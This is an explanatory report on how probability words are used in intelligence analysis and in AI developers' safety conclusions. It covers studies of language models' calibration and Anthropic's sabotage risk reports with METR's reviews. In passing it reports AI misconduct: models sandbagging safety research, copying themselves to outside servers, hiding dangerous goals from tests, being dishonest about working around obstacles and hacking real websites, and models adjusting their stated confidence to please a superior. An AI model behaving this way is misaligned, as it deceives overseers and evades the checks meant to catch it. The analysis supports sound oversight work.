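The American directive that sets out the probability terms also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. The CIA invoked these standards on February 20, 2026, when its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the "retraction or substantive revision" of 19 intelligence products from the past decade. The agency said the products did not meet analytic standards or remain independent of politics (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them from hundreds of reports, and an internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion.

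The agency published redacted versions of three of the 19. They covered women who promote white extremist violence (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). The announcement did not identify a misused likelihood term or an unjustified confidence level in any of the three, or state which of the 19 the agency had withdrawn and which it had revised. It described the three as deviating from "the President's expectations" of independence, which is an awkward standard for independence from politics because the President is a politician.

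Critics see a wider campaign against analysts whose work displeases the administration. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear*, an article on the politicization of US intelligence, that intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence protects their jobs. If she is right, analysts have one more reason to choose safe terms.

The CIA's critics and defenders can't settle the matter from the announcement alone. The Russia review named the sentence at fault, quoted the definition of "high confidence" and described the evidence that fell short of it, so outsiders could check the reasoning, and some disagreed with it. An AI developer that withdraws or downgrades a safety finding should publish the same three things, especially if the person ordering the change also wants the model released.

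## How language models use and read probability words

Kent discovered that his board disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant because an official happened to ask him for the odds. A developer can ask a language model, an AI system that writes text, the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon. Some researchers ask models what number a probability word stands for. Others check how often a model is right when it uses the word, and their results are less reassuring.

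### What number goes with the word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested how 19 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, interpret 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times per expression to rate the probability of an event described that way, from 0 to 100, and to reply with only a number. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of human readers.

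The models ranked the words as people do and put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100. Their numbers for the other words were mostly higher than people's. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, and those for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84 for people and 91 for the models. On average, the models' numbers for these four words are four or five points higher than people's. The gap looked about two points wider for the negative words, but Petridis and colleagues call that difference suggestive because it was barely significant.

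A shift of four or five points is small compared with the disagreement among human readers, whose estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. But the shift is in one direction. If a model writes "unlikely" for a danger it would put at 25%, and approvers read the word as 20% on average, its briefings will consistently understate such dangers by a small amount.

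"Possible" showed the largest difference, with an average of about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People split into a group that takes the word to mean near 0% and a group that takes it to mean about 50%, so their average doesn't describe a typical reader. If three-quarters of readers said 50 and the rest said 0, the average would be 37.5. An answer of 51 therefore matches one of the two ordinary meanings. The prompt may also have encouraged that answer by describing 50 as equally likely to happen or not.

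An approver who reads "it is possible that the safeguard will fail" cannot tell from the sentence which meaning applies. A model may use it to mean an even chance, while the approver reads it as a formality. Kent wanted to keep "possible" free of odds for a similar reason, and neither the American nor the IPCC scale includes the word by itself. Requiring either scale's vocabulary in a model's briefings would therefore remove the word on which models and people differ most.

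Petridis and colleagues also had the models give a short reason with each number. This made each model's answers more consistent for most words, but the models moved further apart from one another and their numbers stayed above people's. Several of the stronger models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent on "possible". Giving reasons also led to new errors in small models. GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale in one attempt at explaining "impossible" and answered 90%. Another small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, answered 1% for "almost certain" because it estimated how likely anyone was to type such a prompt. An approver who sees a paragraph of reasoning beside a rating should check that the reasoning is about the danger being rated.

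### From a number to a word and back

Someone drafting a briefing has to turn an estimate into a word. Petridis and colleagues tested how well models do this and the reverse. They drew 30 numbers between 0 and 100 and asked each model for a word or short phrase to describe each one. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number its phrase stood for. They repeated this five times per number and measured the average distance between the original number and the model's answer.

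A model that always answered 50 would miss by 25 points on average. A model that gives only k different numbers will miss by at least 25/k points on average, because each number has to cover a range 100/k points wide, and the average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its width. The last column below shows roughly how many different phrases a model used when given the same number five times.

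| Model | Different numbers it gave | Lowest possible error | Actual error | Phrases per five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 2.2 |

If a writer used the seven American terms perfectly and the reader took each one to mean the middle of its band, the reader would be off by about 4.7 percentage points on average over the whole scale. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which could choose any phrase, did about as well. The official list would therefore add little precision for the strongest models. Its advantage would be that the approver can look up the terms.

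The test is limited because the same model both writes and reads the phrase. A model that described 30% as "likely" and then read "likely" as 30% would get a perfect score and mislead human readers. Consistent phrasing isn't enough either. GPT-4o mini used nearly the same phrase each time it saw the same number, yet its error was 12.8 points. Four small models did worse than always answering 50, and one of them, Mistral 7B, did no better than chance. A developer that gives routine drafting to a small, cheap model should run this test on that model first.

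Irwin and Mandel found that trained analysts aren't perfectly consistent in the meanings they give probability words either. The best models now seem to be at least as consistent, although the tests of analysts and models are too different for a close comparison.

### How often the model is right when it uses the word

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied when models use a probability word, rather than what number they give for it. They built a table of human meanings for 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. Then they gave models questions in mathematics, science and medicine, with a list of uncertainty phrases to use in their answers, and marked the answers right or wrong.

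An algorithm searched for the set of values that best predicted the marks. Phrases found mostly in right answers received high values, and those found mostly in wrong answers received low ones. When an answer contained several phrases, the algorithm averaged their values. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on a set of science questions, as percentages.

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human value |
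|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 100 | 92 |
| confident | 84 | 90 |
| I think | 71 | 63 |
| almost certain | 68 | 92 |
| very likely | 36 | 85 |
| likely | 0 | 66 |

GPT-4o's answers were slightly less reliable when it said "almost certain" than when it said "I think". The figure for "likely" is hard to take literally, because it would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. Duan and colleagues' fitted values for the model are all multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly 1. That pattern would result if a narrower range had been stretched to run from 0 to 1, so the order of the phrases is more trustworthy than the numbers.

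The algorithm's treatment of rare phrases may also have distorted the results. It pulled the values of similar phrases together, and it judged similarity by shared sequences of three characters or words, probably characters because most of the phrases are only one or two words long. By that measure, "likely" closely resembles "unlikely".

GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models Petridis and colleagues tested, and its error in converting numbers to words and back was only 7 points. It gave the words fairly consistent meanings in that test but apparently didn't follow them when describing its own answers. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may not have the same fault. Still, the comparison shows that testing what a model takes probability words to mean is a poor substitute for checking how it uses them to describe its own answers.

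The phrases carried some information. One way to measure this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% meaning no information. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's phrases scored 41% with the human values, which is worse than guessing, and about 60% with the fitted ones. On the science questions, the fitted values scored 70%.

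A further statistical correction reduced the average gap between GPT-4o's implied confidence and its actual accuracy from 13 points to 3 across three sets of questions. Someone with a few hundred graded answers could therefore make a dictionary to translate a particular model's phrases without changing the model. The obstacle in safety work is getting graded answers, because nobody can grade a statement about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

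### Reading someone else's "likely"

AI systems will also read briefings, to summarize or check them. Belem and colleagues, whose experiments Petridis and colleagues summarize, gave models statements with probability phrases attached and asked how sure the speaker was. The right answer depends only on the phrase, but the models gave higher numbers for statements they rated as true than for those they rated as false. Human readers showed the same bias, but the models' bias was substantially larger.

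Suppose a safety team writes that a model is "likely" to find a way around a safeguard, and an AI system summarizes the report for the approver. If the system rates that danger as improbable, it may interpret "likely" as closer to an even chance and choose a weaker phrase. The approver would then receive a mix of the team's judgment and the system's, attributed only to the team. Printing the numerical range beside the term would make this easier to catch, because a changed number is more noticeable than a changed adjective. The team can also have the system copy every likelihood term word for word.

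### Why a list of terms leaves the estimate alone

A required probability vocabulary governs only which term a writer chooses for an estimate, not how the writer arrives at it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it puts its confidence at 90%. If it is instructed to use the American scale, it will write "very likely" (80–95%) instead of "90%" and be as overconfident as before. The Brier penalty for the overstatement is (0.90 − 0.60)², or 0.09, with the number. With the term, it is (0.875 − 0.60)², or about 0.076, if the reader takes the middle of the band. The penalty is smaller only because the middle of the band is below 90%.

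When a language model uses a probability word, there may be no separate estimate behind it. A model writes text piece by piece, choosing what is likely to come next given its training and the text so far. It may write "very unlikely" in a safety briefing because safety briefings usually contain those words. According to Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, the main weakness of asking models how sure they are is that the reply may reflect a learned style of communication instead of how confident the model has grounds to be.

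Wang and Zhang describe prompts that help reduce overconfidence by asking a model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. A stricter version adds "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to one. A model drafting a safety briefing could similarly divide 100 points among several success rates for a dangerous task, such as below 0.1%, 0.1 to 1%, 1 to 10% and above 10%. It would then have to give some weight to the higher rates before choosing a probability term.

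### Stated confidence and the model's other signals

Researchers with access to a model's inner workings often estimate its uncertainty from the probability it gives each possible next word, rather than from its choice of words. For a true-or-false question, the probability of "true" serves as an estimate of how likely the statement is. This is less useful for free text, because the probability that the next word is "unlikely" isn't the probability of the danger the text describes.

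The other way needs only the model's output. Researchers ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers, often with a second program that judges whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Scattered answers suggest that the model is unsure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Language models' statements about their confidence are less reliable than their internal probabilities and more prone to overconfidence, according to a review by Steyvers and Peters cited by Petridis and colleagues. Petridis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tanneru and colleagues in which the stated scores were close to the maximum whether or not the answer was right. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods of estimating confidence from a model's output alone, using four models and four sets of questions. No method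 was best in every case, but methods that combined several signals did well under most conditions, which is a reason not to rely on stated confidence alone.

Training explains part of the gap. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages and probability words in large collections of text like those models learn from. "100%" was especially common in news articles, where people often claim to be completely certain, and "50%" was more common in books and online comments than in scientific papers. They also checked four sets of the example conversations that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. In three of them, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it, though many expressions were ambiguous.

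The last stage of training, in which models learn from people's ratings of their answers, seems to push in the same direction. This stage uses reward models, which are programs that stand in for human raters. Zhou and colleagues, as cited by Ulmer and colleagues, found that these programs scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training with such scores rewards a model more for writing "the safeguard works" than "the safeguard probably works". In contrast, Tian and colleagues found that the percentages a model stated became better calibrated after this stage, although its internal probabilities became less well calibrated.

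### Training that improves the match

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, and most methods take one of two approaches. In the simpler one, developers set a target confidence for each answer based on the model's internal probabilities or how often its repeated answers agree. They convert the target to a phrase, add the phrase to the answer and train the model on the result. The model then learns to say "probably" for the kinds of questions on which these signals are mixed.

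The other approach uses rewards. In LACIE, one model answers and a second model, acting as a listener, decides whether to accept the answer. Training favors answers based on how confident they sound, whether the listener accepts them and whether they are correct, so it penalizes the speaker for persuading the listener of something false. Other methods reward a model directly when its stated confidence matches the quality of its answer.

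These methods address the link between the words and the model's chance of being right, which a required vocabulary doesn't change, but they are still a small part of the field. Of the 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues collected, 78% only changed the prompt, 14% trained the model on examples, and a few used rewards. Only 19% dealt with uncertainty phrases that appear naturally within the text, as they would in a briefing.

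All this training depends on questions with known answers. It is unclear whether the habit carries over to safety findings, and there is some reason to doubt it. When Ulmer and colleagues tested the same models on school and university subjects, calibration varied drastically by subject. A model that learned from trivia when to say "probably" could still misuse the word when describing the results of a test for dangerous capabilities. Listener training has a further problem, because the listener is a model and an approver may read the same phrase differently.

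### The same question for a different boss

A briefing's reader has some power over its author, and that may affect a model's wording. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions under different roles. In some versions the model played an employee who wanted to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. A neutral version assigned no such relationship.

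In the neutral version, most models expressed no uncertainty, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When the roles involved a strict hierarchy, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often with words and numbers together. People also hedge more with their superiors, so the models were reproducing a human habit.

The accuracy of the expressions also changed, although the questions were identical. For words, the researchers used a measure that equals 1 if a model uses strong phrases only for right answers and weak ones only for wrong answers, and −1 if it does the reverse. Scores ranged from 1 to below 0 across tests that varied both the subjects and the roles. For percentages, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy reached 44 percentage points.

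The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and a trivia quiz with a monarch differs greatly from a release decision. But a safety briefing has the same structure as the employee scenario, because the system writes for executives of the company that deploys it. Those executives can't tell from a single briefing whether "very unlikely" reflects the evidence or the fact that the briefing is addressed to them.

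### AI in intelligence writing

Intelligence agencies have a written standard for probability language and now use AI for some of their writing. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced in April 2026 that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as the work of AI alone, but Defense One's account of the speech doesn't make that claim. The agency hasn't published the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the official probability terms or used them well.

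Ellis expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to have AI "co-workers" within two years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The co-workers are planned to check drafts against the agency's standards, and much of that work suits a machine well. For example, a program can flag a sentence that contains both a likelihood term and a confidence level, a draft that mixes "likely" with "probable", or a judgment that doesn't explain its uncertainty.

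A checker can't determine from the draft alone whether "likely" was the right term, because that depends on the evidence. With the evidence, it could form its own estimate, but if the same model wrote the draft, that estimate would probably share the draft's mistakes.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US military intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified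 the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

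Neither Schuler's account nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) mentions a likelihood term or a confidence level in the report. Three Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the incident, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). An inspector's findings might show whether the report included either.

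A confidence rating would have helped only if it had some basis, and an AI system that can put a finding into the standard format can also fill in "moderate confidence" without one. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and a correctly worded rating would have added to that impression. The officials found the error by going back to the sources. A sentence stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed it would have led them to check sooner.

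Researchers know little about how often such errors occur. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in intelligence work based on public sources and in related investigations. More than 20 named invented content as a concern, but only one intelligence system had a measured rate for the whole process, which was 4% under favorable conditions that others can't reproduce. If each finding independently had a 4% chance of being invented, a briefing with 20 findings would have a 56% chance of containing at least one invention. Few of the studies examined the stages in which analysts verify and report their findings.

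Palmieri and colleagues also describe two cybersecurity evaluations that give opposite impressions of models' judgment. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91%, compared with an average of 72% for human experts. The other evaluation imitated the daily work of threat analysts, who sort through reports, investigate and write up their findings. No model reached a standard that analysts would accept for complex descriptions of attackers or for report quality. Assessing safety evidence is closer to the second kind of task. A developer that wants AI to review its briefings, as Anthropic had Claude do in August 2026, should therefore test the reviewer on whole reports containing planted errors.

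### Tests that machine writers allow

A language model can write the same briefing 50 times, starting afresh each time. This allows several tests that would be impractical with a safety team, whose members would remember the first version.

The simplest test of a model's consistency is to generate many briefings from the same evidence file and count the probability terms. Suppose 40 of 50 drafts call a danger "very unlikely", 8 call it "unlikely" and 2 call it "remote". The approver would normally see one draft, with a one-in-five chance that its term differs from the most common one. If the developer reports the whole count, the approver learns that the evidence does not settle which term to use. An even split between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" would also be useful to know about, because it suggests an estimate near the boundary between the two terms.

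Next, the developer can keep the evidence fixed and change the reader or the stakes. Half the drafts might be written for an executive who wants to launch next week and half for an outside regulator. If "very unlikely" appeared in 40 of 50 drafts for the executive and 25 of 50 for the regulator, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The developer can also change the consequences of a delay, the severity of the harm, or whether the evaluated model is the developer's own or a competitor's. Some of these changes may justify a different recommendation, but the likelihood term should stay the same because none of them changes the probability.

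A drafter that always writes "very unlikely" would pass both of these tests, so the developer also has to change the evidence and check that the words change with it. Failed attempts at a dangerous task are convenient for this test because the upper limit on the success rate is easy to calculate and fits the IPCC's scale.

| Evidence in the file | Upper limit on the success rate | Strongest IPCC term it supports |
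|---|---|---|
| 20 failures in 20 independent attempts | 13.9% | unlikely |
| 200 failures in 200 | 1.5% | extremely unlikely |
| 2,000 failures in 2,000 | 0.15% | exceptionally unlikely |

A drafter that uses one term for all three files is producing boilerplate. A harder version of the test keeps the 200 failures but adds the information that they come from only eight instructions, or that a reference model known to have the skill also failed every time. The drafter should then change its confidence level and its description of the evidence, whether or not it changes the likelihood term.

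The developer can also compare the term in the briefing with a percentage the model gives in a separate session, where it gets the same evidence but not the briefing. The session has to be separate because a model that can see its own "very unlikely" can produce a number to match. If the briefings use "very unlikely" on the American scale (5–20%) and the separate answers center on 35%, the wording fails the only test of sincerity that outsiders can easily run. The mismatch doesn't show which of the two is closer to the truth, but it gives the approver a reason to look at that finding first.

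These tests have to resemble real work. Ulmer and colleagues assigned roles in the prompt, and a model may respond differently to a real evidence file with a real executive's name on it. The results also apply only to the model tested. In the test by Petridis and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used nine distinct values and GPT-5.5 used 15, so a developer that upgrades its drafting model should rerun the tests before comparing a new briefing with an old one.

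## How AI developers word their safety conclusions today

Anthropic's risk reports don't use Kent's table, Directive 203 or the IPCC's scale, though all three are public and any AI developer could adopt them. Since October 2025, Anthropic has described the danger from a series of increasingly capable models as "very low but not negligible", or in similar words.

### From "very low but not negligible" to "low"

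The phrase comes from Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, where it describes sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report's summary has "not completely negligible" instead, and the announcement by Bowman and colleagues has "not fully negligible". The three versions probably mean the same thing, but none comes with a definition.

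The pilot explains that it gives no number because the team did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason not to print "0.3%", but it doesn't rule out a range. Everyone on the team may have put the risk below 1 in 1,000, or one member may have put it at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in a million. Kent's board hid a disagreement of that kind behind the phrase "serious possibility", and readers of the pilot can't tell whether its wording does the same.

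In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment but only "moderately confident" in two claims that support it: that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It can make sense to be more confident in a conclusion than in each claim that supports it. If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that was good at hiding things could make both claims look true when they were false.

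In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, this time with no confidence level. Opus 4.6 was much stronger than Opus 4, which Anthropic had described as unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability.

For each route to catastrophe, Anthropic grades the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak. Several of these grades beneath the headline did fall.

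| Route to catastrophe | Protection | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does safety research badly on purpose | Limited reliance on AI for that research | moderate | weak |
| The model copies itself to an outside server | Monitoring and related safeguards | strong | moderate |
| The model skews decisions in a major government | Monitoring and related safeguards | moderate | weak |

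Anthropic's summary tables for the two models show no improvement in monitoring, or in the evidence that the model lacks bad motives, for any route that appears in both. The same headline could still be right for both models, because "very low" may cover a wide range. But an approver who compared only the headlines would conclude that nothing had changed.

The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used three different wordings to rate four risks. It rated sabotage and the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader has to guess whether "very low" means a lower risk than "very low but not negligible" or the same risk. The rating for novel weapons combines probability and confidence, which Directive 203 forbids within a single sentence. A line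 below the table of ratings describes all four risks as "low".

The wording changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered this its best-aligned model so far but also its most capable, and thought the greater capability raised the risk more than the better alignment lowered it. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the listed routes, and less confidence than it had for earlier models.

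This rating is the most informative because it includes a comparison. The comparison also shows that the developer knew more than "very low" conveys. Anyone who can tell that one very low risk is higher than another has some sense of their sizes, and could write "about twice as high" or "about ten times as high". Without a ratio, readers can't tell how fast the risk is growing. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled with each new model, it would pass 10% after ten models, and the developer could truthfully write "higher than for previous models" in every report.

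The April document also rated the risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes, whereas earlier reports rated the risk of "catastrophic" ones. If the new term covers more, part of the increase could come from the change in definition. In February, Anthropic wrote that harm would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. In April it wrote only that the likelihood would be "higher". The February sentence was one of the few that tied a probability phrase to a described situation, so readers could compare the headline rating with it.

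Anthropic gives no figure in the conclusion of its April document, but it does use numbers elsewhere. It defines a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harm as, for example, a proportional increase of 50% or more. It also reports that the model was dishonest about working around obstacles, or tried to make this harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its responses (two in a million).

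Anthropic again gave Claude Opus 5 a risk rating of "very low" and wrote that the new model gave it no reason to be less confident than before. It raised the rating to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The August report also covers Model 2, an internal system that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so outside researchers will have little chance to check that part of the rating.

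Anthropic seems to have been correct, not just cautious, to raise its risk rating because of uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments still supported "very low". Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its arguments hold and the risk is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 10% chance that they fail and the risk is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure its arguments support. When the estimated risk is very small, most of the overall risk can come from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reaches a similar view without the arithmetic, and would have rated the risk "low" even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's main claims.

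### What METR's agreement covered

Outside reviewers could in principle make up for a vague headline conclusion. METR reviewed both the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report with access to unredacted text and agreed with the conclusion of each. For Opus 4.6, it endorsed the exact wording.

METR graded each important claim for the quality of its reasoning and for whether METR agreed with it. METR defines a "significant" issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the main conclusion, and a "critical" issue as one likely to change that conclusion. The table counts the grades in two METR reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

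| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's verdict on the headline | agree | agree |
| Claims METR graded | 16 | 15 |
| Claims with a significant issue in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Claims METR did not fully agree with | 2 | 6 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the later report. Anthropic revised the pilot in response to METR's comments before METR published its review, and an earlier version of that review listed six significant issues instead of three. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the report as METR first received it. Still, the case for "very low" had more gaps in the later report, but neither the headline nor METR's one-word verdict on it changed.

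One of the weak points was Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR marked its own view as "uncertain". The claim matters because tests that find nothing are reassuring only if the model could not have fooled them. Suppose, as an invented example, that there was a 2% chance beforehand that the model had dangerous goals, and that the tests would catch 95% of such models unless the model could hide. If the tests found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.1% if the model could not hide, but stay at about 2% if it could.

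- If there is a 5% chance that such a model could hide, the risk that remains after a clean result is about 1 in 500.
- If there is a 50% chance that it could hide, the remaining risk is about 1 in 94.

Changing this single claim from "very unlikely" to "uncertain" makes the remaining risk about five times as high. Both levels of risk would probably still count as "very low", so the headline would not show the difference.

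Another of METR's major objections was that the report contained very little evidence that the model's capabilities were limited. For that, Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR wanted more falsifiable predictions, such as which long tasks the model would fail. It also noted that Anthropic never specified how much bad behavior, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic could have answered this last complaint, which is about wording, with a definition.

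METR also disclosed that it would have been less confident in its agreement if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This matters a great deal to an approver, because that part of the support for the conclusion did not exist when the release decision had to be made.

Weeks without a known incident are also weaker evidence of safety if an incident was less likely to be noticed. If a dangerous model would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, a quiet period halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If that chance was 10%, the odds fall by a tenth. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it took a large retrospective review to discover that models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and had hacked real websites in three incidents. That review covered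 tests rather than public use, but it gives a reason to treat the absence of known incidents as weak evidence.

METR's wording isn't always consistent either. Its 2025 review rates the risk from sabotage "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. The two ratings probably seemed equivalent at the time, but ten months later a move from one to the other was news. METR does not automatically agree with the ratings it reviews, however, as METR (2026) showed in its review of the automated research rating.

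### Other developers, and the law

Many safety conclusions state whether a model has reached a capability threshold, without giving a probability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI classifies models by whether they reach "High" or "Critical" capability in fields such as biology. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated research. A threshold is easier to check than a risk rating such as "very low", because outsiders can argue about whether a test result meets it. But a finding of "not reached" omits how close the model came and how likely the testers are to be wrong, and neither "reached" nor "not reached" gives an approver the probability of harm.

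The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with the backing of some 30 governments, instead reports disagreement. The first edition, published in January 2025, described expert opinion on whether people might lose control of AI in the next several years as ranging from implausible to likely. An approver learns more from that range than from a single compromise adjective, although it doesn't show how many experts held each view.

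No law requires developers to state their safety conclusions on a standard scale. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may choose the format, and a one-word score such as "moderate" is enough. They must also describe what would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk, which is close to what Directive 203 requires of analysts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, in their own words. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets no scale for the conclusions.

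California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In its February risk report, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and explains that it deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but perhaps not in Anthropic's sense. A reader who knows only the statute could therefore take "very low" as a promise about a much wider range of accidents than Anthropic intended.

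SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Unfortunately, the prohibition could discourage numerical estimates. A cautious lawyer may prefer "very low" to "1 in 10,000" because "very low" is hard to prove false, whereas someone could attack the number as unreasonable. The exception should help a developer that gives a sincere number and explains where it came from.

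### One conclusion in four vocabularies

Rewriting Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4.6 in each of the official vocabularies shows what an author can leave out by writing "very low but not negligible". The figures in the last row and the grades of confidence and evidence are invented.

| Vocabulary | The conclusion rewritten | What the author has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's table | "Sabotage that leads to catastrophe will almost certainly not occur" (2–12%), or "Such sabotage is possible" | Whether anyone can put odds on it |
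| Directive 203 | "There is almost no chance (1–5%) of such sabotage. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because …" | Why confidence is not higher, and what would change the judgment |
| IPCC scale | "Such sabotage is exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)", or only "medium evidence, high agreement" | Whether the evidence is good enough to state a probability |
| Numerical range | "The chance of such sabotage in the next year is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500" | The order of magnitude, the period and the baseline |

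Kent's scale fits worst. The middle of its range for "almost certainly not" is 7%, and hardly anyone would call a 7% chance of catastrophe very low. Authors who can't estimate the odds are left with only "possible". The pilot's authors couldn't agree on a precise figure. Kent's scale would have required them to decide whether they could agree on a rough one, whereas "very low" let them imply odds without committing to any.

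Directive 203's lowest band is also too high for such a risk. The directive would help mainly by requiring an explanation beside the rating, including what would change the judgment. Anthropic already had most of this material. Near the end of its Opus 4.6 report, it lists circumstances that would undermine the argument, such as a score above 60% on a test of covert sabotage or a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. An approver could act on those conditions, but they appear about 40 pages after the rating.

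Under the IPCC's rules, Anthropic could not use a likelihood term for Mythos Preview because it reports only "moderate" confidence. METR's doubts about Opus 4.6 would probably rule one out too. The conclusions could then describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. This would show the approver that the case is incomplete, but it would not provide a probability.

A numerical range requires the author to specify the most. The phrase "later catastrophic outcomes" has no end date, but a probability needs one, because a risk of 0.1% a year grows to about 1% over ten years. The author also has to choose a baseline. Anthropic explains that its rating applies both to the risk its models add to that from other companies' systems and to the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. With ten such developers, each adding an independent risk of 1 in 1,000,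 the industry-wide risk would be about 1 in 100, though both risks may be "very low".

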